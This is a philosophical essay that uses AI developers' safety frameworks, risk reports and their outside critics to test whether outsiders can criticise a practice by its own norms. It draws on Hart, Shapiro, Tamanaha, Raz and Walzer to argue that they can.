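# Can outsiders criticise AI developers' safety claims, or only describe them?

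## The question, the critics and the argument against them

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In what they publish about safety, they promise precautions, report that they ran tests, and judge that the risk from a model is low. People outside the companies respond that a developer broke its promise, reported something false or judged badly. Whether these people are in a position to criticise is a version of a question that legal philosophers and social theorists have long asked: can someone outside a practice fault its members by the practice's own rules, or only describe what the members do?

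*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It counts companies as developers if they train such systems from scratch or significantly extend what the systems can do, but not if they only build products on someone else's model.

Many of the disputed statements appear in a safety framework, a policy in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by AI governance researchers. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recalls their hope that a company would have a reason to work urgently on certain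 protections once it had stated in writing that it was unsafe to train a model with certain capabilities without them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centres on a table of capability thresholds. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For this threshold, Anthropic lists the protections it will maintain, including automatic filters, access controls and rewards for people who find ways round the filters. Another column gives what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and has issued nine versions of it, five of them in 2026.

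Not every sentence in such a document is a promise. Anthropic separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it declines to commit to alone. It describes the goals in a companion document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as "not hard commitments", so a critic who quotes one of them as a pledge is misreading it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' conduct, asks companies to make clear when they are explaining a plan and when they are committing to it.

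### Three kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is any public statement a developer makes about safety. Such claims include promises, reports of fact and judgements of risk. These fail in different ways, so a real example of each is useful.

Anthropic promises in its framework to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outsiders can check whether the reports are on time. But a promise can also be too weak to begin with, and someone who objects to it for that reason is not claiming that the company broke it. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put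 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

An entry of 19 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains an example of a report that a test was done. In February the company had set itself the goal of developing an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, the scheme that pays outsiders for finding such breaks. In October it reported that it had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Whether that comparison took place is a matter of fact. The entry also records the goal as completed, which is a different sort of claim because someone had to judge whose findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

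The third kind depends almost entirely on judgement. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from its models' ability to automate AI research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed about the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a judgement can be right for poor reasons or wrong despite careful reasoning, and it depends heavily on exactly what is being judged. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it stated in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based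 on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

### Who the critics are

The people who dispute such claims differ in how close they are to the company. The most distant are members of the public, some of them eminent. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names two Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signatories. One of their objections is that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. Nathan Calvin, another outside critic, listed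 nine complaints about the company, from its spending on computing power to its draft legislation. Amodei replied at length with a list of costly decisions that he thought counted in its favour, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

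Scorecard writers follow several companies at once. AI Lab Watch has a scorecard and a separate page recording developers' commitments. In July 2026 a third-party review concluded that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Third-party auditors, such as METR, check a developer's claims from outside the company, often using non-public information. Regulators and other public authorities can also compel developers to answer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

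Rival companies know the technology and stand to gain from a competitor's embarrassment. The closest example is an individual, Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival developer xAI and signed the statement against Anthropic.

Other critics build the systems, or used to. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports on safety researchers who publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February and warned of the risks. According to Reuters, some researchers still at Anthropic have joined the recent warnings about AI that improves itself. In its framework, the company promises to keep a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer.

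Only current staff are insiders in the plain sense of working for the developer, whether or not they accept its rules. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, people from outside who are to have employee-like access. These evaluators are partial insiders, so the line between insiders and outsiders is becoming less clear.

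### The argument that outsiders can only describe

Someone who wanted to set aside most of these critics at a stroke could reason as follows.

1. To criticise conduct by a norm is to apply that norm from the internal point of view.
2. Only members of a practice can take the internal point of view on its norms.
3. Outside critics are not members of the developer's practice.
4. So outside critics can only describe what the developer does.

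"Internal point of view" is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for accepting a rule as a standard for guiding and criticising conduct. On this reasoning, everyone else can only offer external description, which means stating what people do, or which rules they accept, without applying those rules oneself.

Suppose an outsider writes "the company released the model before publishing its tests", and then "the company should not have done so". The first sentence describes the order of events, and the second applies a norm to them. If the argument is sound, the outsider can make only the first claim. She can add that the company has a rule about publishing tests before release and that its staff take the rule seriously, because those are also descriptions, but she cannot conclude from them that the company should not have released the model when it did.

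In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and listed several ways in which it "fell short". One was that it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended. The list is still on Anthropic's page of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). By the argument above, Anthropic was criticising itself when it wrote this, but an outsider who noticed the same delay could only have described it.

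The argument has some force when applied to AI companies. No legislature passed Anthropic's framework. A designated member of staff decides how to interpret it, that officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board approves changes to the text. A defender can say that these rules are how one group has chosen to govern itself, and that an outsider who invokes them is like a passer-by enforcing the rules of a house she has never lived in.

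The argument also needs an unstated premise. Premises 1 to 3 imply only that outsiders cannot criticise by the developer's norms. The conclusion that they "can only describe" follows only if applying a norm from inside and describing it from outside are the only two things a speaker can do with it. The practice in question is also the developer's own, whereas Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The argument would need a further premise about that law to apply to him.

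### Four things "insider standing" can mean

Premise 1 is about acceptance, which is an attitude, premise 3 is about membership, and premise 2 connects the two. People who complain that a critic "isn't an insider" can also mean that she doesn't know enough, or that she is the wrong person to complain. So "insider standing" may refer to acceptance, membership, knowledge or entitlement, and the argument changes depending on which is meant.

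On the first reading, which concerns acceptance, only someone who accepts a norm can criticise by it, and outside critics do not accept the developer's norms, so they cannot criticise by them. The second premise is then a claim about what particular people think, which would have to be settled person by person. A reader with no tie to Anthropic who sincerely holds that it ought to publish its Risk Reports on time could criticise it by that norm, while an employee who regards the whole framework as public relations could not.

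Using membership as the test reverses both results, so the cynical employee qualifies and the sincere reader does not, whatever either believes. The argument then excludes entire classes of critic, such as signatories, scorecard writers and METR. However, its defender has to say which group counts, because Pearl is not on Anthropic's staff but has a fair claim to belong to the field of AI research.

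The argument from knowledge holds that outsiders lack the facts needed to tell whether a promise was broken or a risk is low. Companies and auditors come closer to making this argument than any other against outside criticism. In a November post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside observers find it difficult to gauge the rate of progress because most research happens within the companies. Brundage and colleagues hold that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Even people who read an audit can lack the facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative.

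But this version does not support the numbered argument's conclusion, because missing facts limit description at least as much as criticism. An outsider who does not know when the company published its tests cannot assert even the first of the invented sentences. Knowledge also comes in degrees, and employment alone does not determine how much someone knows. Anthropic undertakes to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while regular-clearance staff generally get a version with minimal redactions. Finally, missing information affects some of the three kinds of claim more than others. The date of a Risk Report is public, but the evidence behind a judgement of low risk may not be.

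Entitlement concerns who may reproach whom. Philosophers call it standing to blame and distinguish it from whether the blame is deserved. The argument here is that a critic must have the right to address blame to the developer, and that outside critics lack it, perhaps because they have done the same thing or because the matter is none of their business, so the developer owes them no answer. It applies most obviously to a rival with weaker safeguards and to a former employee who helped build the system she now condemns, but it applies equally to a current employee who did the same. None of this affects whether the criticism is true. A critic could be right that the company should not have done something, and could know it, even if she has no standing to blame the company. Legal standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court, is a separate matter that courts decide by their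 own rules.

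## Describing behaviour and criticising it by a rule

The case against outside critics relies on its second premise, that only members of a practice can take the "internal point of view" on its norms. "Internal point of view" is a term from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Whether Hart's work supports the premise depends on what he thought a rule was, which he explained by comparing rules with habits.

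### Habits and rules

In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of his book, Hart finds three differences between a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights and a rule that men bare their heads on entering a church. Someone who only counted how many people did each thing would see little difference, because most of the group do it when the occasion arises, and a few exceptions don't matter in either case.

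One difference between a habit and a rule is that departing from a rule attracts criticism. If a man keeps his hat on in church, the others regard it as a lapse and press him to conform, whereas nobody need object if a regular cinema-goer stays at home one Saturday.

The group also thinks that his keeping the hat on justifies the criticism, and he generally agrees unless he is a hardened offender. Without this view, the disapproving looks would be only another regular pattern of behaviour in churches.

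Finally, a group can share a habit without anyone knowing that it is shared, but a rule exists only if at least some people regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Hart calls this the internal aspect of rules, and illustrates it with chess. An observer could record that players all move the queen in the same way. The players also have views about how everyone should move it, which they express by criticising others and themselves, demanding that people conform, and accepting that such demands are justified, using words like "ought", "must" and "wrong".

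Hart did not think this attitude was a feeling, since people can accept a rule without feeling compelled. A group can also have a rule even if a minority break it and refuse to see it as a standard for anyone. Hart declined to say how many people must accept the rule, and compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

Suppose a company has published a risk report every spring and autumn for several years. This could be a habit or a rule. To find out which, we would have to know what people at the company think and do when a report is late. Anthropic provided some evidence of this kind when it reviewed its first year under its safety framework. It listed an evaluation finished three days late among its shortcomings, and people don't usually regard a break in a mere habit as a shortcoming. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company can publish self-criticism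 for effect. On Hart's account, the test is whether some of the staff actually regard the interval as binding on them.

Hart uses the distinction in the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. He argues against the theory, which he attributes to the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin among others, that to say someone has an obligation is to predict that he will probably suffer if he disobeys. Hart points out that a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he has bribed the court and has no chance of being punished. His more fundamental objection is that a breach of a rule gives people a reason to react with hostility, and is not just grounds for predicting that they probably will. A man who gives a gunman his money to avoid being shot is "obliged" to hand it over, but he has no obligation to.

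Statements about AI companies divide in the same way. "The company will get bad press if its report is late" is a prediction, and it could be true even if the company had no duty to publish anything. "The company ought to publish on time" applies a standard to the company, and it could be true even if no journalist would notice the delay. If outsiders can only describe, they cannot make the second kind of statement.

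### Shapiro on insiders and acceptance

Hart introduces the two points of view in the same chapter. Someone can take an interest in a group's rules as an onlooker who doesn't accept them, which Hart calls the external point of view, or as a member of the group who is guided by them, which he calls the internal point of view.

Hart's "internal" point of view is easily read as the insider's. Legal Theory Lexicon's *The Internal Point of View* (2004), an introduction for law students, equates the internal point of view with that of participants, typically judges, and the external one with that of outsiders. If Hart meant this, premise 2 is close to true by definition.

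Scott Shapiro argues in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that Hart can't have used "internal" to mean "the insider's". Hart complained that some theories define the internal point of view out of existence because they are built around the "bad man" made famous by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wants to know the law only so that he can avoid its sanctions. The bad man is an insider, since he lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it. If "internal" meant "the insider's", a theory built around him would be about the internal point of view, and Hart's complaint would make no sense. Shapiro concludes that "internal" means "internalized" and refers to the narrower attitude of someone who has accepted the rules as a standard.

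We can infer from this what Hart meant only if his complaint against Holmes was coherent, but there is little reason to doubt that it was. Hart also noted that a group can have a rule even if some members refuse to treat it as a standard. Those members are insiders, but they lack the internal point of view.

Shapiro then separates the practical point of view, that of someone who must decide how to respond to the rules, from the theoretical one, that of someone who studies them. A person with a practical interest may accept the rules or, like the bad man, not accept them. A person with a theoretical interest may describe the group through its members' beliefs and attitudes, which Shapiro calls the hermeneutic point of view and attributes to Hart himself. Or she may be a behaviourist, who records only how often people comply and what happens to those who don't. Hart counts acceptance as internal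 and everything else as external, so Shapiro warns that "external" is dangerously ambiguous. It can mean that someone rejects a rule or merely that she is studying it.

For example, four people might have something to do with a company's rule that it must publish a risk report at least every six months.

An employee drafts the report, thinks it ought to appear on time, and complains when a colleague misses the deadline. She takes the internal point of view because she accepts the rule, not because she works at the company. If the company asked her to survey her colleagues' attitudes to the deadline, she could do so as an observer. Shapiro notes that observers are often, but not necessarily, outsiders.

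A cynical executive who approves the report on time because he fears a lawsuit, and would skip it if he thought he could get away with it, is the bad man. But cynical reasons alone don't make someone a bad man in this sense, because Hart thought that people could accept rules out of long-term self-interest, tradition, or a wish to do as others do. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to collect their pay. So if the executive thinks that keeping to the safety rules is good for the share price, and so resolves to follow them and holds his colleagues to them, he has accepted them.

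Some philosophers think that this makes acceptance too easy. Diamond (2019), in *The Internal Point of View Restored*, a review of work by Philip Pettit, argues that someone who takes the internal point of view must be motivated by the rule itself, not by a crude calculation of costs and benefits. On this stricter view, the executive who is thinking of the share price may well be like the bad man, who hasn't accepted the rule. Kaplan (2023), in *The Internal Point of View*, says that philosophers still lack an adequate account of the attitude, despite all that has been written about it. Shapiro's conclusion doesn't depend on which view is right, because both allow for insiders who haven't accepted the rule.

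An auditor interviews the staff and reports that they treat the six-month limit as binding and were embarrassed when they missed it. She is describing their attitudes, so her point of view is hermeneutic. If she then writes that the company should have published in March, she is criticising the company by the rule herself, and no longer reporting what the staff think. One person can take several points of view in the same document, so we have to identify the point of view of each sentence separately.

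Waluchow, in *Lessons from Hart*, points out that when a historian and a person who accepts a rule both say that a duty exists, they can mean different things. The historian's claim is true if people in the group behave and think in the required way. The person who accepts the rule is making a normative claim, and someone who disputes it will probably argue that there is no good reason to follow the rule. So one way to tell what the auditor means by "the company had a duty to publish" is to ask what would make her withdraw it. If she would withdraw it on learning that the staff had stopped caring about deadlines, she was probably describing them, but if she would criticise them for not caring, she was applying a standard of her own.

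A statistician who has only a list of publication dates and the news coverage that followed each one can say that gaps of more than six months are rare and that bad coverage tends to follow them. From this behaviourist point of view, he can't tell whether six months is a rule, a habit or a coincidence. Legal Theory Lexicon makes the same point with an anthropologist from Mars, who could note regularities in how people on Earth behave but couldn't say what their laws require without asking what the legal texts mean to those who use them. Critics who quote a company's safety framework are not in the statistician's position, because they have read the rule.

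### Accepting a rule from outside the group

Premise 2 says that only insiders can have the internal point of view. Holmes's bad man is an insider who lacks it, so he is not a counterexample, and Shapiro doesn't claim to provide one. Shapiro describes the internal point of view as an attitude held by "certain insiders", and the practical half of his classification covers insiders who must decide how to respond to the law, but not outsiders who accept the rules. A defender of premise 2 could therefore agree with everything Shapiro says about Holmes.

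According to Shapiro, someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises others who don't, doesn't criticise others for making such criticisms, and expresses her own criticisms in evaluative language. Anybody can do most of this. A reader with no connection to Anthropic can criticise it for publishing a Risk Report late, agree that other people are right to do the same, and say that the company "should" have been quicker. But she can't intend to publish the report on time, because it isn't hers to publish. In a postscript to his book, Hart says that people who accept a rule treat it as a guide to their own future conduct as well as a standard for criticism. The defender can say that the reader has only half of this attitude.

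But the same is true of many people in Hart's church. The rule there is that men must bare their heads, so a woman in the congregation can neither obey it nor break it. It would be strange to say she can't accept it, since she may be the one who nudges her husband when he forgets. She is ready to apply the rule to anyone it covers, including herself if it covered her. The reader can be ready in the same way. If she ran a company that had made the same promise, she would think she had to publish on time. If she wouldn't think so, she hasn't accepted the rule, but an employee could fail in the same way.

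The woman belongs to the congregation, so her case shows only that people can accept rules that don't apply to them. Suppose she moves to another town and leaves the congregation, but still thinks its men should take off their hats, and says so when she visits. Her attitude to the rule hasn't changed. The congregation may now feel that it is none of her business, but that is an objection to her right to complain, and it would be odd to express it by telling her that she no longer accepts the rule.

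A defender of premise 2 can still point to Hart's text, which refers to a member of the group. Tamanaha (1996), in *The Internal/External Distinction and the Notion of a "Practice" in Legal Theory*, thinks Hart made two mistakes in that sentence. Hart identified the internal point of view with acceptance and the external one with non-acceptance, and he associated the internal with participants and the external with observers. These pairings leave out the participant who doesn't accept the rules and the outsider who does. Hart did discuss the participant who doesn't accept them, and said that this person's view "very nearly reproduces" the external one, so he didn't think membership was enough for the internal point of view.

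Hart may have thought that the internal point of view required membership as well as acceptance. That reading is consistent, and his theory suggests why membership would matter. He was explaining what it takes for a group to have a rule. If ten thousand strangers think that a company should publish a risk report every month, the company doesn't have a rule requiring it unless people in the company accept one. Membership therefore helps to settle whose rule it is. It doesn't follow that only members can accept the rule and hold the group to it.

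This limits what outsiders can truthfully say. A critic who tells a company "you broke your own rule" is partly making a claim about the company, and that part may be false if nobody there treats the supposed rule as a standard. (Hart allowed that a law everyone ignores can still exist if officials accept what he called a secondary rule that makes it valid.) But the critic could still say that the company ought to have had such a rule and followed it. Waluchow recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point against Hart, using vegetarians who claim that everyone has a duty not to eat meat. Almost no society has a social rule against eating meat, so they can't be reporting one, but their claim still makes sense. Hart conceded that his account applied only to conventional rules, where the fact that others conform is part of people's reason for accepting the rule. A critic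 who says that companies should test dangerous models before release need not be relying on a convention.

Which group the defender has in mind also matters. Hart lists rules requiring honesty and the keeping of promises among those that societies treat as obligations. The people who wrote Anthropic's promises and the people who read them both belong to a society that accepts these rules. So even if only members of a group could criticise by its rules, someone outside the company could still criticise it for breaking its word.

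Premise 2 is therefore false if "members" means the people who work for the company. The defender could save it by counting everyone who accepts a norm as a member of the practice, but then premise 3, that outside critics aren't members, would be false of every outsider who accepts the norm. The premises don't exclude outsiders as a class on either definition. They may not even exclude outsiders who reject the norm. Joseph Raz argued that people can say what a norm requires without accepting it, which would undermine premise 1.

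### Understanding a practice without joining it

Someone who gives up on premise 2 may still feel that outsiders don't really understand what goes on inside these companies. Social theorists had a similar argument about whole societies. It began with the philosopher Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). According to Tamanaha, Hart cited this book as his source for the internal view.

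Winch argued against social scientists who hoped to explain behaviour by causal laws, as physicists explain the movements of objects. He thought that understanding an action means grasping its point, which depends on rules shared by the people in what he called a form of life. If a woman raises her hand in a meeting, she may be voting or asking to speak, and someone who knows only how her arm moved can't tell which. Winch even claimed that all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules. People needn't be able to state these rules, or be conscious of them, but they should be able to recognise them when someone else spells them out.

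Even if Winch is right that the statistician with his list of dates doesn't understand what the company is doing, it doesn't follow that one has to work there to understand it. Winch accepted that an observer may be able to state rules that the participants have never put into words, so he can hardly have thought that only participants could know them. He also said that one can report that some people believe the earth is flat without believing it. Understanding a practice means learning its rules, and people can do this without taking part. Someone who has never played chess can learn enough to see that a move is illegal.

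Understanding a practice from outside can take a lot of work, though. Tamanaha complains that few of the sociologists and anthropologists who study law have learned legal language, although no anthropologist would claim to see a foreign culture from the inside without speaking its language. Critics of AI companies can make the same mistake. Anthropic's two statements in November about AI-assisted research looked contradictory to anyone who missed that one was about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Critics can avoid such misreadings by finding out what the company means by its terms, which doesn't require working there.

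Other theorists objected that Winch made people seem too obedient. Tamanaha quotes the social theorist James Bohman's summary of the objection, which is that people often don't follow their society's rules and frequently use them to further their own interests. If a company's staff cite a safety policy when it supports a decision they have already made and forget about it otherwise, an outside critic who knows the policy's text thoroughly may still misunderstand how the company makes decisions. She would need evidence of how staff use the policy.

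Winch also argued that standards of logic arise from particular ways of life, so we can't use the logic of one to evaluate another. This comes closer than anything in Hart to saying that outsiders can only describe. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre disagreed. They thought it permissible, or even inevitable, to judge whether another society's beliefs were rational. If Winch was right and each AI company had its own way of life, nobody could fault its safety claims by the standards of ordinary science.

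Tamanaha gives a good reason to think that this doesn't apply to institutions within one society. Winch's examples were entire cultures and religions, so far from modern science that they shared few standards with it. Law and science developed in the same culture and have much the same ideas about evidence, impartiality and truth, so Tamanaha sees no problem with judging law from the standpoint of science or morality. AI companies and their critics have at least as much in common. They mostly agree on what a test is for, even when they disagree about whether one was adequate. Even Winch accepted that people can hold beliefs that are irrational by the standards of their own society, which leaves room for criticising them by those standards.

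### Tamanaha's account of observers and participants

Tamanaha thinks that legal scholars have confused two questions about the study of a practice. One is whether the observer has ever taken part in it. The other is whether she pays attention to what the participants think they are doing, or only to patterns in their behaviour. His examples are books about judging. Benjamin Cardozo was a judge who described how judges think. Dworkin also took account of how judges think, but he had only been a law clerk. The sociologist Donald Black had not been a judge and looked only for patterns. Participants rarely study their own activity only as a set of patterns, though Tamanaha suggests that the judge Richard Posner arguably did so.

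Tamanaha uses "internal" differently from Hart, which can cause confusion. For Tamanaha, taking an internal view of a practice means describing it with the participants' understanding in mind. The auditor who interviews staff about their deadlines does this, so her view is internal in his sense, but it is external in Hart's because she reports a rule without applying it. Someone who confuses the two meanings could argue that the auditor must take the internal view to understand the company, that the internal view involves accepting its rules, and that she therefore can't understand the company unless she accepts its rules. Each premise is plausible, but the first uses Tamanaha's meaning and the second uses Hart's, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Legal scholars have continued to debate the distinction since Tamanaha wrote, and Charles Barzun has argued against the distinction itself.

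For Tamanaha, evaluation comes after description. Once an observer has described how participants see their practice, she can withhold judgement, endorse their norms or criticise them. Her method does not dictate which, so an outsider who only describes has chosen to do so. Participants who reflect on their own work have the same choice. Cardozo, for example, described judging, endorsed some of it, criticised some of it, and offered advice.

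Tamanaha also objects to Hart's definition of the internal point of view as acceptance. Participants in a practice may be committed to its norms, but they may also be detached, manipulative or playful, or so used to the norms that they never think about them. Tamanaha says we have to look at particular cases to find out which, and that a corrupt judiciary could function quite effectively even if most judges were cynical about the rules they applied. His objection is weaker if Shapiro is right that Hart was naming an attitude that some insiders have and others lack. Hart and Tamanaha still disagree about officials, because Hart thought a legal system could not exist unless its officials accepted its basic rules. But they disagree less than it seems, because Hart counted acceptance out of self-interest, and many of Tamanaha's cynical judges would qualify. Neither Hart nor Tamanaha thinks we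 can tell someone's attitude to a rule from the fact that she works under it.

Tamanaha's distinction between practices and institutions, which he takes from MacIntyre, also creates a difficulty for the third premise. Judging is a practice and a court is an institution. Likewise, evaluating AI models is a practice and a company such as Anthropic is an institution. People at METR take part in that practice without working for a developer. Outsiders can't take part in everything a company does, however. Only people with authority at the company can decide to release its models, just as only someone who holds the office of judge can take part in judging. An evaluator who has never made such a decision observes it from outside, but Dworkin also observed judging from outside when he wrote about it.

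Tamanaha does ask critics to interpret people charitably before judging them. He draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says that we can't make sense of other people unless we take most of their beliefs to be true. The more error an observer finds in a group's beliefs, the more likely she is to have misunderstood them. Tamanaha applies this to legal scholars who said they took lawyers' beliefs seriously, but did so mainly to dismiss them as false consciousness. He thought this gave us reason to be suspicious of the scholars' understanding, though it didn't prove them wrong. A critic who decides that everyone on a company's safety team is either lying or deluded should likewise be suspicious of her conclusion, and check whether she has misread what they are trying to do.

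## Criticising a company by its own standards and by others

The argument against outside critics assumes that people who criticise conduct by a rule must have accepted the rule. An example from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and student of Hart's, makes this doubtful. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagines telling a vegetarian friend at a dinner party not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The speaker eats meat himself and doesn't think his friend has any real reason to avoid it. He is only saying what his friend should do from a vegetarian's point of view.

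The other conversation comes from *The Authority of Law* (1979). An Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert on it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both men know that he isn't giving his own view of how people ought to live. Raz called this kind of statement detached, because the speaker uses the language of duty without committing himself to the duty.

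A detached statement isn't a report of anyone's beliefs either. Raz pointed out that the Catholic could be right about an obscure point of rabbinical law even if nobody else shared his view. Hart later accepted that his division of statements into internal and external had left out detached statements.

Anyone can make a detached statement about a safety framework. Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026, and its policy allows at most six months between reports, so a reader can say that it should publish the next one by the end of February 2027. She can say this even if she thinks that Risk Reports are useless or that nobody should build these models. Her statement is about what the policy requires, not how the staff regard the deadline, so she would withdraw it only if she learned that she had misread the policy or that Anthropic had amended it.

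A defender of the argument can reply that the Catholic isn't criticising anybody. If his friend ignores the advice, the Catholic can say that the friend has broken rabbinical law, but he doesn't think the friend has done anything wrong. Similarly, a reader who thinks Risk Reports are useless and notes that one is late has compared the company's conduct with a rule, but she hasn't said that the lateness matters.

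This objection is correct, but the critic can add a premise that she does accept. Suppose the vegetarian had promised his daughter to give up meat, and she had cooked him separate meals for a year because of it. His meat-eating friend could then sincerely tell him that he shouldn't eat the dish, because the friend thinks it's wrong to break the promise, even though he sees nothing wrong with eating meat.

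A critic of Anthropic can argue in the same way:

1. Under its published policy, Anthropic had to do a certain thing by a certain date.
2. It didn't do it.
3. A company should keep published promises on which other people rely, unless those people release it or it has a good enough justification for breaking them.
4. So if people relied on this promise, and Anthropic had neither a release nor a justification, it did wrong.

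Step 1 is a detached statement. Step 3 is the only standard that the critic has to accept, and it isn't one of the company's rules. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a similar principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing that she wants to be assured of it, you must do it unless she consents to your not doing it or you have a special justification. Scanlon had in mind one person assuring another, whereas a company publishes its policy to nobody in particular. A critic who relies on his principle therefore has to show that the company meant to assure people and that some of them wanted the assurance.

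The defender could point out that this critic is still applying a norm from Hart's internal point of view, but that norm is the one about promises, which doesn't belong to the company. So premise 1 is false of the company's own rules, because she can use them to find fault without accepting them. If premise 1 is instead about the norm she uses to condemn the company, it may be true, but then it doesn't help to exclude outsiders.

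### Walzer's connected critic

The political theorist Michael Walzer thought that the best critics share the values of the people they criticise. The "connected critic" he describes in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) cares about the society he criticises, argues from values its members already hold, and stands only slightly apart from them. Walzer objects to the idea that a critic must first give up every local loyalty and look for principles that belong to no society in particular.

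Walzer's examples are two biblical prophets. Jonah goes to the foreign city of Nineveh and announces that it will fall in forty days. He doesn't appeal to the city's laws or history, of which he seems to know nothing. Amos addresses the people of Israel, who know the laws and history he has in mind. He accuses their merchants of waiting impatiently for the sabbath to end so they can go back to cheating the poor with false weights. Walzer prefers Amos, whose criticism draws on a whole way of life. Amos also condemns neighbouring kingdoms, but mostly for atrocities in war and similar crimes, which Walzer thinks violate a minimal code that any people could be expected to know.

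Walzer also offered a reason why critics can usually find principles to appeal to. He took from Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci the idea that a ruling group has to present its interests as everybody's interests, and so publicly endorses principles that others can turn against it. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the November statement against Anthropic, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". If this is true, it explains why the statement's criticism has some force, since such branding works only on people who care about safety, and they can ask whether the company is safe.

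The story of Amos also shows that a connected critic doesn't have to belong to the institution he criticises. Amos came from Judah, the southern kingdom, and preached at Bethel in the northern one, where the priest told him to go home and prophesy there. Many AI safety researchers are in a similar position with Anthropic. They share its worries and much of its vocabulary but don't work for it.

Connection can make criticism harder, however. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86*, AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little. *AISN #86* suggests this may be because the company's leaders are "roughly" the field's only funder, and critics fear for their grants and careers. The Center led the campaign against Anthropic, so it isn't neutral, and its claim about funding is sweeping. But it is easy to believe that people hesitate to criticise those who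 may pay them. It also isn't obvious that connection makes criticism more persuasive. In the Bible, Nineveh repents as soon as it hears Jonah, a foreigner, while Amos is told to leave when he criticises his fellow Israelites.

A more serious objection is that the people a practice harms may share none of its values. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the values Walzer calls shared may just be those of a group that has long dominated another. The problem is worse when the people at risk have no part in the practice. Imagine a farmer who has never heard of Anthropic and doesn't care whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds advanced AI first. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, the pandemic could still kill her. It would be absurd to require her to base her objection on the company's mission statement.

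Walzer could answer that his minimal code covers her case, since being killed by a weapon is something anybody may object to. That seems right, but it means strangers can criticise after all, though with fewer principles to draw on. His preference for connected critics is then advice about how to criticise well, and doesn't exclude anyone.

### Weaker and stronger immanent criticism

Immanent criticism holds people to standards already present in their own words or practice. In its weak form, the critic points out that people said they would do one thing and did another. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi calls this "internal" criticism in *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014) and distinguishes it from the more ambitious kind she defends.

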